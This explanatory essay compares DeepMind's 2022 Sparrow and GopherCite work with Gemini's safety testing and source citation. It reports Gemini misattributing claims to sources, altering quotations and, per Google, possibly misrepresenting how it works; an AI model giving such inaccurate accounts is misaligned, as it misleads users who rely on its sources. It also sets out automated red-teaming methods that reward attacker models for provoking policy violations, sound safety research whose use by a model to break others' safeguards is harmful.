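*Red teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. In February 2022, seven months before Sparrow, DeepMind published a way to do it without human testers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions and a chatbot answer them, then used a classifier to judge whether each answer was offensive. The question writer and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher. The classifier was a much smaller Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

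The first model wrote half a million questions from a one-line prompt asking for a list. The chatbot gave offensive answers to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the first model for provoking offensive answers, which raised the rate to more than 40 percent. By then 78 percent of the questions contained the same word, because the model had learned to repeat what worked. A milder version of the training produced questions about as varied and as difficult as those of paid human attackers.

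About 36 percent of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of the model's. Because people and models attacked differently, Perez and colleagues presented testing with a model as one tool among many, to be used alongside human testing.

The team could also usually redirect the method to a new kind of behaviour by spending a few minutes on the prompt. They used it to find groups of people whom the chatbot discussed more offensively than others on average, a distributional harm of the kind that Sparrow's rule classifier could not detect.

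Four of the paper's nine authors also worked on Sparrow, which used the method in training. Chinchilla generated hostile questions for Sparrow to answer during reinforcement learning. DeepMind still relied on people to judge whether Sparrow broke its rules, and the 8 percent violation rate came from human testers.

### Gemini 1.0 and its harm types

Google's team got harmful queries for Gemini 1.0's 20 or so harm types partly from people and partly from language models. It prompted the models with a policy and keywords, such as the hate speech policy and words for a particular group. Each model-written query therefore targeted a policy chosen in advance, much as each of Sparrow's testers had a rule to target. The team also used automated red teaming, which picked out queries that had already made Gemini violate a policy.

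The team built its text tests in a similar way. Human testers collected and checked starting examples for each category, a language model generated more, and people reviewed the results as the team filtered and rewrote them. The tests covered 12 languages, and both automatic classifiers and human annotators judged the responses. Medical advice and harassment had the most room for improvement in these tests. Medical advice was also one of the five rules that Sparrow's training had failed to improve.

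Google kept two sets of these queries. The developers used one while they worked on the model. A group outside the development team used the other to inform release decisions, and gave the developers only general findings so that they could not train the model to pass that test.

### The Gemini 2.5 system

*Gemini 2.5* describes automated red teaming as a game between a population of attackers and the model under test:

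1. Google's team sets an objective for the attackers, such as getting an answer that violates a policy or one that is needlessly unhelpful.
2. The attackers, which are Gemini models with suitable prompts, question the target in ordinary language. They have no access to its parameters.
3. Judges score the exchanges, for example against a set of policies. The judges are also Gemini models, some of them fine-tuned for the job.
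4. The attackers use the scores as a reward signal to improve their attacks.
5. The team turns the failures into new tests and training examples.

The team directs the attackers and judges with policy guidelines, topics in the news and past problems. Some of the policies come from human experts, who help the team build them into the judges. Gemini writes others, and people review these before the team uses them. People wrote all of Sparrow's rules. Google doesn't say how often reviewers change or reject Gemini's proposals, so it is hard to tell how much control the review gives them.

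The system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour for each area it tests. At 2,000 an hour, it would take seven hours to match the roughly 14,000 conversations that people annotated for Sparrow's rules. Google has also extended the method to tone, neutrality and helpfulness, and some of its findings have led to changes in the policies.

The attacker, the target and the judge are all versions of Gemini, so they may miss the same problems. Suppose Gemini classifies "Many people in your position put it in an index fund" as general information, while most people would call it financial advice. The attacker is unlikely to try to elicit that kind of answer, and the judge will pass it if it comes up. Perez and colleagues had warned that a language model's biases would limit both the questions it wrote and the classifier's verdicts. Expert policies and human red teaming reduce the risk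 only for problems people think to check.

For automated red teaming, Google cites a 2022 DeepMind paper by Perez and colleagues, along with two later papers. The Perez paper came before Sparrow, which Google does not cite for the method.

### What the violation rates measure

Google published the following results from automated red teaming. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Dangerous-content violations | Helpfulness violations |
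|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.3% | 9.5% |

A violation rate depends on the attacker as much as on the chatbot, so rates of 24.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8 percent for Sparrow do not show that Gemini is three times as easy to break. People attacked Sparrow, while the attacks on Gemini came from models that learn from their successes. In the experiment by Perez and colleagues, the same chatbot and classifier gave a rate of 3.7 percent with one set of questions and more than 40 percent with another, and the sets differed only in how the team had produced them.

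Google also doesn't say what it counted to get the percentages. They might be shares of single answers, whole conversations, or objectives that an attacker could pursue repeatedly. A difference in what was counted could account for the whole gap. A chatbot that failed on 8 percent of independent attempts would fail 22 percent of tests that allowed three attempts and 28 percent of tests that allowed four.

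The remaining differences are in what was tested and who judged the answers. Sparrow's 8 percent is an average over 18 rules, including mild ones, while Google's first column covers only dangerous content. Google used Gemini models to judge Gemini's answers, whereas people decided whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

Comparing the models in the table with one another is safer, and the fall from 43.5 to 24.3 percent is large. But Google trains its models on failures that this system finds, so part of the fall may come from newer models learning to resist these particular attackers.

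On Google's other automated tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash was less helpful than Gemini 1.5 Flash, but automated red teaming found fewer helpfulness violations in the newer model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's violations on English text were only 0.9 percent lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's on the fixed tests. Those tests cover all the content policies, so the last two results could both be right, but neither kind of test gives a single measure of how safe Gemini is.

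### People with one rule each

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports a study much closer to Sparrow's probing. Laura Weidinger and John Mellor, who led it, had both worked on Sparrow, as had the last author, William Isaac. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot that the paper calls only "a proprietary model".

Software filled in a template to produce each tester's instructions. Each set specified one rule from a content-safety policy, how aggressive the tester should be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group of people to target. The tester chose a topic, held the conversation, and recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other.

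The weak point in Sparrow's probing was the tester's own verdict, since testers might count a near miss as a success. STAR had two other people read each conversation, rate on a four-point scale whether the chatbot had broken the rule, and explain why. If their ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a rating with reasons. The STAR team kept all three ratings. The Sparrow team had printed an office discussion in which colleagues corrected one another's reading of a reply, and STAR made a written version of that exchange part of its procedure by adding the third rater.

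Weidinger and colleagues also matched raters to rules, with medical professionals judging conversations about medical advice and fact-checkers judging those about public affairs. Raters like these could also apply Gemini's medical policy, which requires knowing the medical consensus.

For hate speech and stereotypes, the raters usually belonged to the group that the tester had targeted. The team also had outsiders rate some of the conversations to see whether this mattered. Members of the targeted group found that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, against 41 percent for outsiders. On stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The paper gives two different figures for outsiders on both rules combined, 30 and 39 percent, so the overall size of the effect is uncertain. Testers who belonged to the targeted group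 were no better than others at making the chatbot break the rules.

Even with this structure, raters did not agree more than Sparrow's had. Agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 for Sparrow's specific rules. The policies and raters were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Some disagreements came from gaps in the instructions, which left raters split on whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and on whether to blame the chatbot when a tester had pushed it into a bad answer. Clearer rules could settle both questions, but other disagreements depend on what a reader finds offensive.

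Assigning rules did control what people tested. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations into 20 themes, using conversations from STAR, from two red-teaming exercises with more open instructions, and from real use that users had flagged as unsatisfactory. About 42 percent of STAR's conversations fell into two themes concerning gender and race, as the instructions intended. Conversations from the more open exercises clustered around other topics, such as malicious requests and passwords, so giving testers more freedom did not produce wider coverage.

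About 30 percent of the conversations that real users flagged were about advice and recommendations, compared with about 1 percent of STAR's. Many of those complaints probably had nothing to do with safety, since users also flagged conversations about software. But assigned rules direct testers only to faults that somebody has already listed. Sparrow's open-ended probing had shown the same limit when about one conversation in thirty contained harms that no rule covered.

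Like Sparrow's probing, STAR gave each tester one written rule to attack, so the element is *matching*. STAR's reference list doesn't include the Sparrow paper. The STAR paper does acknowledge an inspiration for its set of instructions, but the citation is broken and appears as a question mark.

### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

STAR doesn't show how Google tests the models it releases. In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google says that specialist teams outside the development group carry out human red teaming "across the policies and desiderata". The desiderata are positive aims, such as helping the user. Google doesn't say whether each tester receives one policy, how many conversations they hold or who judges them. For Gemini, then, measuring how often people can get the model to break one rule at a time is *similar only*.

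The teams tested Gemini 3 Pro for a wider range of problems outside the strict policies than they had with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found nothing egregious. This testing is the closest equivalent to Sparrow's open-ended probing. Google also lists possible deterioration over long conversations as one of the model's two main risks. Single-prompt tests would miss that, whereas STAR's testers held conversations averaging 16 turns.

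The published numbers are changes from one model to the next. On the automated test of text safety, Gemini 3 Pro's violations were 10.4 percentage points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which could mean a fall from 50 percent to about 40, or from 11 percent to almost nothing. Google DeepMind reported a rise of 0.10 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro over Gemini 3 Pro, and similar results from human red teaming. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash lists it as 1.17 points worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash. Readers can't add these changes to follow Gemini's safety over time, because Google revises the tests and warns that results in different cards are not comparable.

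The testing that Google describes at greatest length for Gemini 4 concerns much more serious dangers than Sparrow's rules did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It assesses how much the safeguards against misuse cover and how well they withstand attack in two areas, cybersecurity and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Outside testers also took part. These tests check whether someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, so they would not detect a chatbot that gives share tips or claims to have feelings.

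## Does Gemini show its evidence the way GopherCite did?

Gemini can search the web and link its answers to pages, but it doesn't show the user the supporting passage as GopherCite did. Google has not published any method for ensuring that Gemini's quotations are exact. In 2025 journalists found serious sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers about the news, at least three times the rate of any other assistant they tested.

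### Links in the Gemini app

An answer in the Gemini app may come with a Sources button, below or within the text, that opens a panel of links. Google's help page *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes these links as content related to parts of the answer. They can lead to public websites, files the user has uploaded, or the user's own emails and documents. A related page may not support the answer. For example, a page saying that Lake Placid hosted the Olympics twice is related to the claim that it hosted them three times, but contradicts it. Some answers have no links, and Google gives no rule for when to expect them.

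If Gemini copies a large amount of text from a web page, the app adds that page to its list of sources, as Bard did. Google does not promise to do this for a one-sentence quotation, the kind GopherCite used as evidence.

Google also helped users check answers with the double-check feature it had built for Bard. Google still explained the feature on its help page in May 2024, and its *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned in 2025 that the pages the feature found might be inaccurate. By October 2026 the help page described the Sources button and no longer mentioned double-checking. Google may have withdrawn the feature or only moved the explanation.

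The app also offers Deep Research, which Google launched in December 2024. It drafts a research plan that the user can change, spends several minutes searching and reading, and writes a long report with links to its sources. Deep Research can draw on dozens of pages, while GopherCite used a single quote, so the reader has far more to check. Checking 60 links at two minutes each would take two hours.

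### One grounded answer, step by step

Google gives more detail to developers, who can build Gemini into their own programs. They can switch on *grounding with Google Search*, which lets Gemini look things up and returns links tied to parts of its answer. In its documentation, which lists Gemini 4 Argon among the supported models, Google uses a football question as the example:

1. The developer's program sends Gemini the question "Who won the euro 2024?" and permits it to use Google Search.
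2. Gemini works out whether a search would improve the answer. In the example, a summary of its reasoning notes that it needs the result of the final.
3. Gemini writes a search query, "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", and runs it.
4. Gemini processes the results and writes two sentences. Spain beat England 2–1 in the final, and this was Spain's record fourth European title.
5. The program receives the answer with two annotations. One ties the first sentence, characters 0 to 56, to a page on Al Jazeera's site. The other ties the second sentence to a page on UEFA's site.

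Each annotation holds a web address, the name of the site, and the positions where the linked text starts and ends, but no words from the page. Google's sample program prints a line labelled "Cited text" under each link, but it takes that text from Gemini's own answer, so displaying it would only repeat Gemini's claim. The record of the search contains only suggested searches to display, not the passages that Gemini read.

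A reader could check GopherCite's answer without leaving the screen. With Gemini, the reader has to open the page and find the right sentence.

Google's example shows the format, but its positions are illustrative, so it doesn't show how accurately Gemini places its links. The second range stops two characters before the end of the answer, and the ranges in a June 2026 version of the documentation ran well past the end.

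Gemini's search has advantages over GopherCite's. Gemini writes its own queries and can run several, as WebGPT could. In the June version of the example, two sites support the second sentence, which GopherCite's format did not allow.

### Does the evidence come with the answer or after it?

GopherCite wrote its claim and its quote as one string, with the source page in its input. Gemini also reads search results before it answers, but Google doesn't explain how pages are matched to sentences. Gemini might mark its sources as it writes, or a separate program might compare each finished sentence with the search results and attach the closest page. In the second case, a link, like one from double-check, would not show where Gemini got the claim.

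Google has hinted that it uses the second method for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results and that more than a billion people use. A customised Gemini model produces them, and Google says its search systems identify high-quality results "to support the information presented in the overview". This sounds like finding pages to fit a text, though the wording is too loose to be sure. Diaz (2026), in *Only the facts*, reported in October that Google was making the links in its AI search answers more prominent so that people could check facts.

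Asking Gemini would not settle the question. Google warns in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, and gives citing sources as an example.

GopherCite's quotes did not settle where a claim came from either, as Menick and colleagues acknowledged, but the reader could at least see them.

### What Google trained Gemini to do

Google's clearest link to GopherCite is in the factuality section of *Gemini*, its 2023 report on Gemini 1.0. Google wanted the model to stay faithful to any text supplied in the prompt. One version of this task is answering a question from supplied snippets with fine-grained citations, for which the report cites the GopherCite paper (Menick et al.). Google also wanted the model to *hedge*, or admit that it can't answer, when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer or the question rests on a false premise.

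The team taught these behaviours through supervised fine-tuning on specially collected examples and through RLHF. It then compared Gemini Pro with a version that lacked the factuality training.

| Test | Without factuality training | With factuality training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions that contained errors | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Answers that the supplied text supported | 40.2% | 60.0% |
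| Unanswerable prompts on which the model hedged | 0% | 69.3% |

People checked the first two results by hand, and for the second they used Rashkin and colleagues' standard for support. Even after the model was trained, the supplied text did not support about two in five of its answers.

This is the closest Google has come to describing training like GopherCite's. But Google doesn't say whether raters had to judge support every time they compared two answers, or whether a reward model learned to predict those judgements, as GopherCite's did.

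Google ran those tests without letting Gemini search. In another experiment it let a version of Gemini Pro use tools by writing short pieces of code. Accuracy rose from 59.0 to 68.0 percent on Natural Questions, which DeepMind had also used for GopherCite, and from 39.2 to 70.8 percent on a set of questions about current events. The larger gain makes sense, because a model can't have learned about events that happened after its training. GopherCite's 80 percent on Natural Questions is not comparable, since it measured raters' approval and not accuracy.

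By 2025 Google was training its models to search. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.0 was the first family trained to call tools like Google Search directly, and Gemini 2.5 learned to reason about the results and search again to verify an answer. Google describes these abilities but not the rewards used to train them. The rewards may score whether a cited page supports the claim, or only whether the answer is right.

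### Google's own tests of factuality

Google DeepMind released a public test called FACTS Grounding in December 2024. Each of its 1,719 tasks supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for an answer based on it. Three AI models from different companies judge whether the answer addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports it. These checks closely resemble GopherCite's "plausible" and "supported" ratings, which human raters gave.

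A year later Google DeepMind expanded this into a suite of four tests. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first at release, and every model averaged below 70 percent.

| Test | What it measures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Keeping to a supplied document | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| Search | Answering questions with a web search tool | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Parametric | Answering factual questions from memory | 63.2% | 76.4% |
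| Multimodal | Answering questions about images | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Average | | 62.1% | 68.8% |

The newer model was much better at finding answers but somewhat worse at keeping to a document. GopherCite had shown the opposite problem on common misconceptions, where it gave answers that were supported but false. The scores in the table date from December 2025, before Gemini 4.

None of the four tests checks whether a page that Gemini links to supports the sentence beside the link. People who use the app need to know whether it does, and GopherCite's raters had to decide a similar question.

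### Journalists check Gemini's sources

Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries made this check for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of four assistants 30 real audience questions in 14 languages, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, including accuracy and whether the source the assistant provided supported its claims.

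| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini was no less accurate than the other assistants. Journalists found significant errors of fact or quotation in 18 to 22 percent of each assistant's answers. But readers often could not check what Gemini told them. In 42 percent of its answers, it gave no link to any specific page. In 54 percent, it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, compared with at most 4 percent for any other assistant. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed several points to CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

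Gemini's quotations were often wrong too. Of its 290 answers that contained a direct quote, about 58 (20 percent) had significant problems with the quote's accuracy, compared with 4 percent for Copilot. In one answer, Gemini reported that people called Viktor Orbán "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that did not appear in the source it gave. In another, it added words to a line from a Radio France programme about Elon Musk. GopherCite's constrained sampling would have blocked both errors.

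The Radio France answer also contained a worse mistake, which was that Gemini used a satirical programme as evidence in reply to a serious question. An exact quote from the programme would have been just as misleading, like the Red Bull slogan that GopherCite quoted.

The 72 percent figure may overstate the problem for ordinary users. Every question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its pages. Results also varied between broadcasters, and on the BBC's questions, 47 percent of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since they were judging how rivals for their audience used their work, and the report calls for more control over that use.

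None of this explains why the other three assistants did so much better with the same questions and judges. The BBC had run a smaller test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the others cut their rate of significant sourcing problems on BBC questions to 10 to 15 percent, while Gemini's rate hardly changed. Gemini did become more accurate, as the share of its answers with significant errors fell from 46 to 25 percent.

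### Google's response and later tests

Google does not seem to have responded to the study in detail. Reuters asked the companies for comment but cited only an earlier statement on Gemini's website that welcomed feedback. Google also tells users in its help pages that Gemini may be inaccurate and that their feedback helps improve it.

The study had probably not been repeated by July 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the 2025 results at a United Nations event that month. Gemini's answers in the study came from 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times. Newer models may cite better, but Google's *Release Notes* for the app list no change to how it shows sources between late September 2025 and July 2026.

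In an earlier test, more than half of Gemini's responses included an invented or broken web address, whereas GopherCite's filter on page titles ruled out invented sources. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, even though the researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the article.

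In 2026 testers were still finding that chatbots rely on poor sources. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covers a test by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims circulating online and got misinformation both before and after publishing articles on those claims. These findings are about chatbots in general, so they don't show whether Gemini has improved.

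### Does Gemini decline to answer?

In places Gemini does something loosely similar to GopherCite's abstention. Google trained Gemini 1.0 to hedge, but no separate score can block its answers. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, comes closer to GopherCite's threshold. At its launch in March 2025, Google said AI Mode would show web links instead of an AI answer when it lacked high confidence in the answer's quality. Google has not explained how it measures confidence or whether support from sources counts towards it.

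The Gemini app seems to have moved the other way. Gemini gave 12 of the 13 refusals in the BBC's first test and none in the second. Across all broadcasters, the four assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. They should probably have refused some of the questions they answered. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that this was a misconception, suggested that science fiction films might have caused the confusion, and gave no sources. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of a planned eight days, because their spacecraft malfunctioned. GopherCite would probably have withheld an answer without evidence.

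If Gemini had refused more often, it would also have withheld some good answers, as GopherCite did. A company competing for users has an obvious reason to avoid that.

### Grading Gemini's evidence

| Element in GopherCite | Nearest thing in Gemini | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A quote shown beside every claim | Links, sometimes tied to particular sentences | Similar only |
| Software that keeps every quote exact | Nothing published, and frequent misquotation in the 2025 test | Not described |
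| Evidence written together with the answer | Search results read before answering, with no account of how links are attached | Similar only |
| Training to cite supplied text | The same task in Gemini 1.0's factuality training | Credited |
| Raters who judge support in every training comparison | People who judged support when testing Gemini 1.0 | Similar only |
| Withholding answers with a low reward score | Hedging in Gemini 1.0, and links in place of answers in AI Mode | Similar only |

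Apart from the credited task, we can't trace any of these to GopherCite, because other search products offered them too. LaMDA and WebGPT already cited web pages. Perplexity launched a search engine that put numbered citations in its answers in December 2022, and Microsoft added linked footnotes to Bing's chatbot in February 2023. Google was competing with both when it added links to Gemini, so it would have had reason to add them even if DeepMind had never built GopherCite.

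A guaranteed verbatim quote would have been much better evidence of descent from GopherCite, since neither LaMDA nor those early commercial products were built around one, but Google has published no counterpart to it. The credit in the Gemini 1.0 report shows that the team knew GopherCite and trained a related skill, but that skill was citing passages already supplied in the prompt. Google has not said whether it used the same training for the links Gemini now gives to pages it finds itself.

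## Why did some parts not carry over?

Google did without Sparrow's rule-by-rule human verdicts, most likely because language models had become cheap and good enough to do the judging. Gemini's lack of GopherCite's exact quotes had more to do with the kind of product Google wanted. Google has published so little about its recent training that some of the parts that seem to be missing may still be in use.

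### What is missing

| Element of the 2022 work | Nearest thing in Google's documents | Would users see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts on one rule at a time, used to train a classifier | Human feedback on single responses in Gemini 1.0, with no account of what raters judged | No |
| Evidence shown to raters during training | Human feedback on factuality, with no description of the rating screen | No |
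| Exact quotes guaranteed by software | Nothing | Yes |
| Withholding answers with a low reward score | Training to hedge, and links in place of some answers in AI Mode | Partly |
| Discussion with a model to help raters judge | Published research, but nothing about Gemini's training | No |

The last element was only a plan in 2022, so Google had no working method to adopt. DeepMind also dropped part of GopherCite within six months. Sparrow showed a short search extract instead of a selected quote, because Glaese and colleagues had only 2,048 tokens for everything the model read. That limit no longer applies, as Google DeepMind lists a maximum input of a million tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, nearly 500 times as much.

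### The price of human judgement

DeepMind collected 14,576 probing conversations for Sparrow, and Glaese and colleagues call such conversations "expensive to collect". Raters supplied about 27,500 verdicts on rules, from 284 on sexual aggression to 4,302 on claiming to have feelings. It is hard to know how many verdicts a rule needs. Sparrow got better at avoiding financial advice with 1,013 verdicts, but not at avoiding medical advice with 1,168.

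Checking each conversation against every rule takes far more work. When DeepMind did this for 1,078 conversations, two people judged each rule, and nobody judged more than five rules per conversation. At that rate, 23 rules take ten people per conversation, and 300 rules would take 120.

DeepMind also had to protect its raters, so it began with strict limits on how much harmful material they saw and raised the limits only if raters reported no ill effects. In 12 of 533 surveys (2.3 percent) completed after probing tasks, raters reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar work without harmful language. Among people who judged finished conversations, 13 of 209 (6.2 percent) did. The figure was 62.3 percent in an earlier study of toxicity rating, though that study had a different design. Protecting raters is a good reason to go slowly, but these results don't suggest that it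 made the work impossible.

Generating eight answers for every reply is also expensive. As a rough guide, Google charges developers $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a 500-token answer costs about a fifth of a cent and eight cost 1.5 cents. Over 100 million replies, the difference is about $1.3 million. Google's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and it was willing to pay for some extra answers in 2023, when Bard showed users several drafts.

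Cost is probably not the whole explanation. Human judgements can be reused, and almost a third of the comparisons that trained Sparrow's preference model (23,412 of about 73,300) came from GopherCite. Scoring a reply against an extra rule takes little computation. Google also still pays for other kinds of human judgement. Its Gemini 3 Pro model card lists human-preference data, and specialist teams still attack each model by hand.

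The amount of computation needed explains even less about why quotes and abstention did not carry over. Constrained sampling, which keeps quotes verbatim, only filters the next piece of text as the model writes it. Abstaining below a reward threshold takes one extra score per answer, or none if the system has already ranked several drafts.

### Models as judges

In the year Bard launched, Google researchers tested whether AI could replace human raters. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared training a small version of PaLM 2 on human preferences with training it on preferences from a large PaLM 2 model, a method called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

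The researchers gave the large model two replies, and it output the probability that each was better. It tended to favour a reply because of its position, so they ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. People then judged the finished models.

| What people judged | Supervised fine-tuning only | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
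|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the fine-tuned model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

People preferred the output of the model trained on AI labels to that of the model trained on human labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue, which is no real difference. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

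The harmlessness result matters most here, because Sparrow depended on human judgments of harm. But the human labels in this study came from Anthropic's data and recorded which of two replies was safer. DeepMind instead had Sparrow's raters judge one rule at a time, which made them more consistent. The study therefore shows that AI labels can beat general human preferences about harm, but leaves open whether they would beat Sparrow's rule-by-rule judgments.

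Human labels were also an inexact standard. Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three replies only 67 percent of the time. For summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model that Lee and colleagues used as a labeller matched human preferences 78 percent of the time, and the smallest 62.7 percent. People in an earlier study had agreed with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time. If the trend with size continued, Gemini would be a considerably better labeller than these PaLM 2 models.

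Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. A language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the researchers calculated

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

where *P*(*i*) is the probability that the model gives to the score *i*. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4, the reply scores 7.2. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained on the same labeller's preferences through a reward model 60 percent of the time.

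One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the chatbot's early replies and becomes less reliable as the chatbot changes. In 2022, DeepMind dealt with this by repeatedly collecting new judgements from its raters. A prompted judge makes that unnecessary, and it closely resembles the Critic that Google later described for Gemini 2.5. The two projects also shared at least one researcher, Johan Ferret, a contributor to *Gemini*.

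Later reviews agree that AI labels are good enough for much of this work. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI feedback can match or exceed human feedback. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for summaries and dialogue, but it isn't independent support because it relies on the study by Lee and colleagues. It adds that AI labels are biased, and describes new methods for correcting many of them with a few good human labels. A 2025 book, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces how developers first used AI to replace human preference labels, and more recently to grade answers against rubrics. Google's published methods moved in the same direction between Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 2.5.

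The Gemini 1.0 team preferred policy concepts to collections of examples because harmful queries keep changing. To show how its safety training had improved, the team asked an earlier Bard and the newer Gemini for a website claiming that the Earth is flat. Bard wrote one, with a headline about "the Myth of a Round Planet". Gemini objected, pointed to NASA, and suggested that a satirical page should be clearly labelled. Google chose this example, so it shows what the team was aiming for but is weak evidence of how well the training worked.

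AI judges still make mistakes that matter. In August 2026 Google DeepMind manually reviewed the failures that its automated tests had found in Gemini 3.7 Flash, and again most were false alarms or not egregious. Lee and colleagues themselves warned that AI labels could pass on a model's biases. In fields such as medicine and law, both of which Sparrow had rules about, they recommended treating trained human experts who follow strict policies as the gold standard.

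Glaese and colleagues wanted rules partly so that users and affected groups could help decide how a chatbot should speak. Having a model interpret the rules also reduces that influence. Anyone could still write a rule for a Critic, but the model alone would determine what it meant in a doubtful case.

An AI judge is a good substitute for a rater, but not for a quote that a reader can check.

### A general product, released often

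Google releases models much faster than DeepMind produced research systems in 2022. Google DeepMind's list dates the model cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash 19 May, 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. These are the dates of the latest updates, so they only approximate the release dates. The last three are about three weeks apart, which leaves little time to recruit and train people, collect thousands of conversations and then train a model on them.

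Speed alone doesn't rule out the method. DeepMind collected Sparrow's rule data from many models as the work went on and trained one classifier on all of it. Google could do the same and add new judgements gradually.

The wider range of uses is a better explanation. DeepMind chose to build a chatbot for factual questions partly because success and harm are easier to define there than in general conversation. Google wanted a product that could also write code, plan trips and edit documents. Kavukcuoglu presented Gemini 4 Argon as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. He emphasised cybersecurity and long tasks in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), which announced the next model on 28 October.

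Some of Sparrow's rules don't suit a product like Gemini. Under one of them, Sparrow could never claim to have taken an action in the real world, because it could only converse and couldn't, for example, send emails. Gemini works inside Gmail and can use other Google services, so it may have to break that rule to answer truthfully. Quoting a source for every claim is also of little use in a computer program or a birthday message.

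People use Gemini for more than factual questions, which explains why Google wouldn't put a quote beside every answer, but not why answers about the news have none. Google could show quotes for factual questions alone. Sparrow already decided case by case whether to show evidence.

Competition probably explains more about abstention. Google measures how often Gemini refuses harmless requests and counts a lower rate as an improvement. The model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash includes such a test, along with results on coding, legal work, biology and video, but it describes no test of whether an answer's sources support it. A developer that reports needless refusals but not unsupported answers has more reason to reduce the refusals than the unsupported answers. This is an inference from what Google publishes, and Google may test for both internally.

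### Where the researchers went

At least eight of Sparrow's 34 authors contributed to Gemini 1.0. The Sparrow paper lists who did what, so we can compare these authors' earlier work with what survived to see whether some parts disappeared because the people who understood them left.

| Part of Sparrow | People credited with designing it | Those who worked on Gemini 1.0 include |
|---|---|---|
| Rule reward model | Glaese, McAleese, Aslanides | Glaese, as lead for human data |
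| Preference reward model | Trebacz, McAleese, Aslanides, Firoiu | Trebacz |
| Experiments with human raters | Trebacz, McAleese, Mellor, Chadwick, Weidinger | Trebacz, Chadwick |
| Analysis of bias across many replies | Uesato, Rauh, Comanescu, Huang, Hendricks | Rauh, Comanescu, Hendricks |

The other two of the eight are Phoebe Thacker, who helped run Sparrow's data collection, and Boxi Wu, one of its project managers.

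The last row fits the record well. Google credits only one Sparrow method in Gemini's testing, the bias score, and at least three of the five people who designed Sparrow's bias analysis worked on Gemini. But the first row is evidence against the idea that Google lacked the right people. One of the three designers of the rule classifier led Gemini's work on human data and could have proposed using it, yet Google still described a single reward model for Gemini 1.0.

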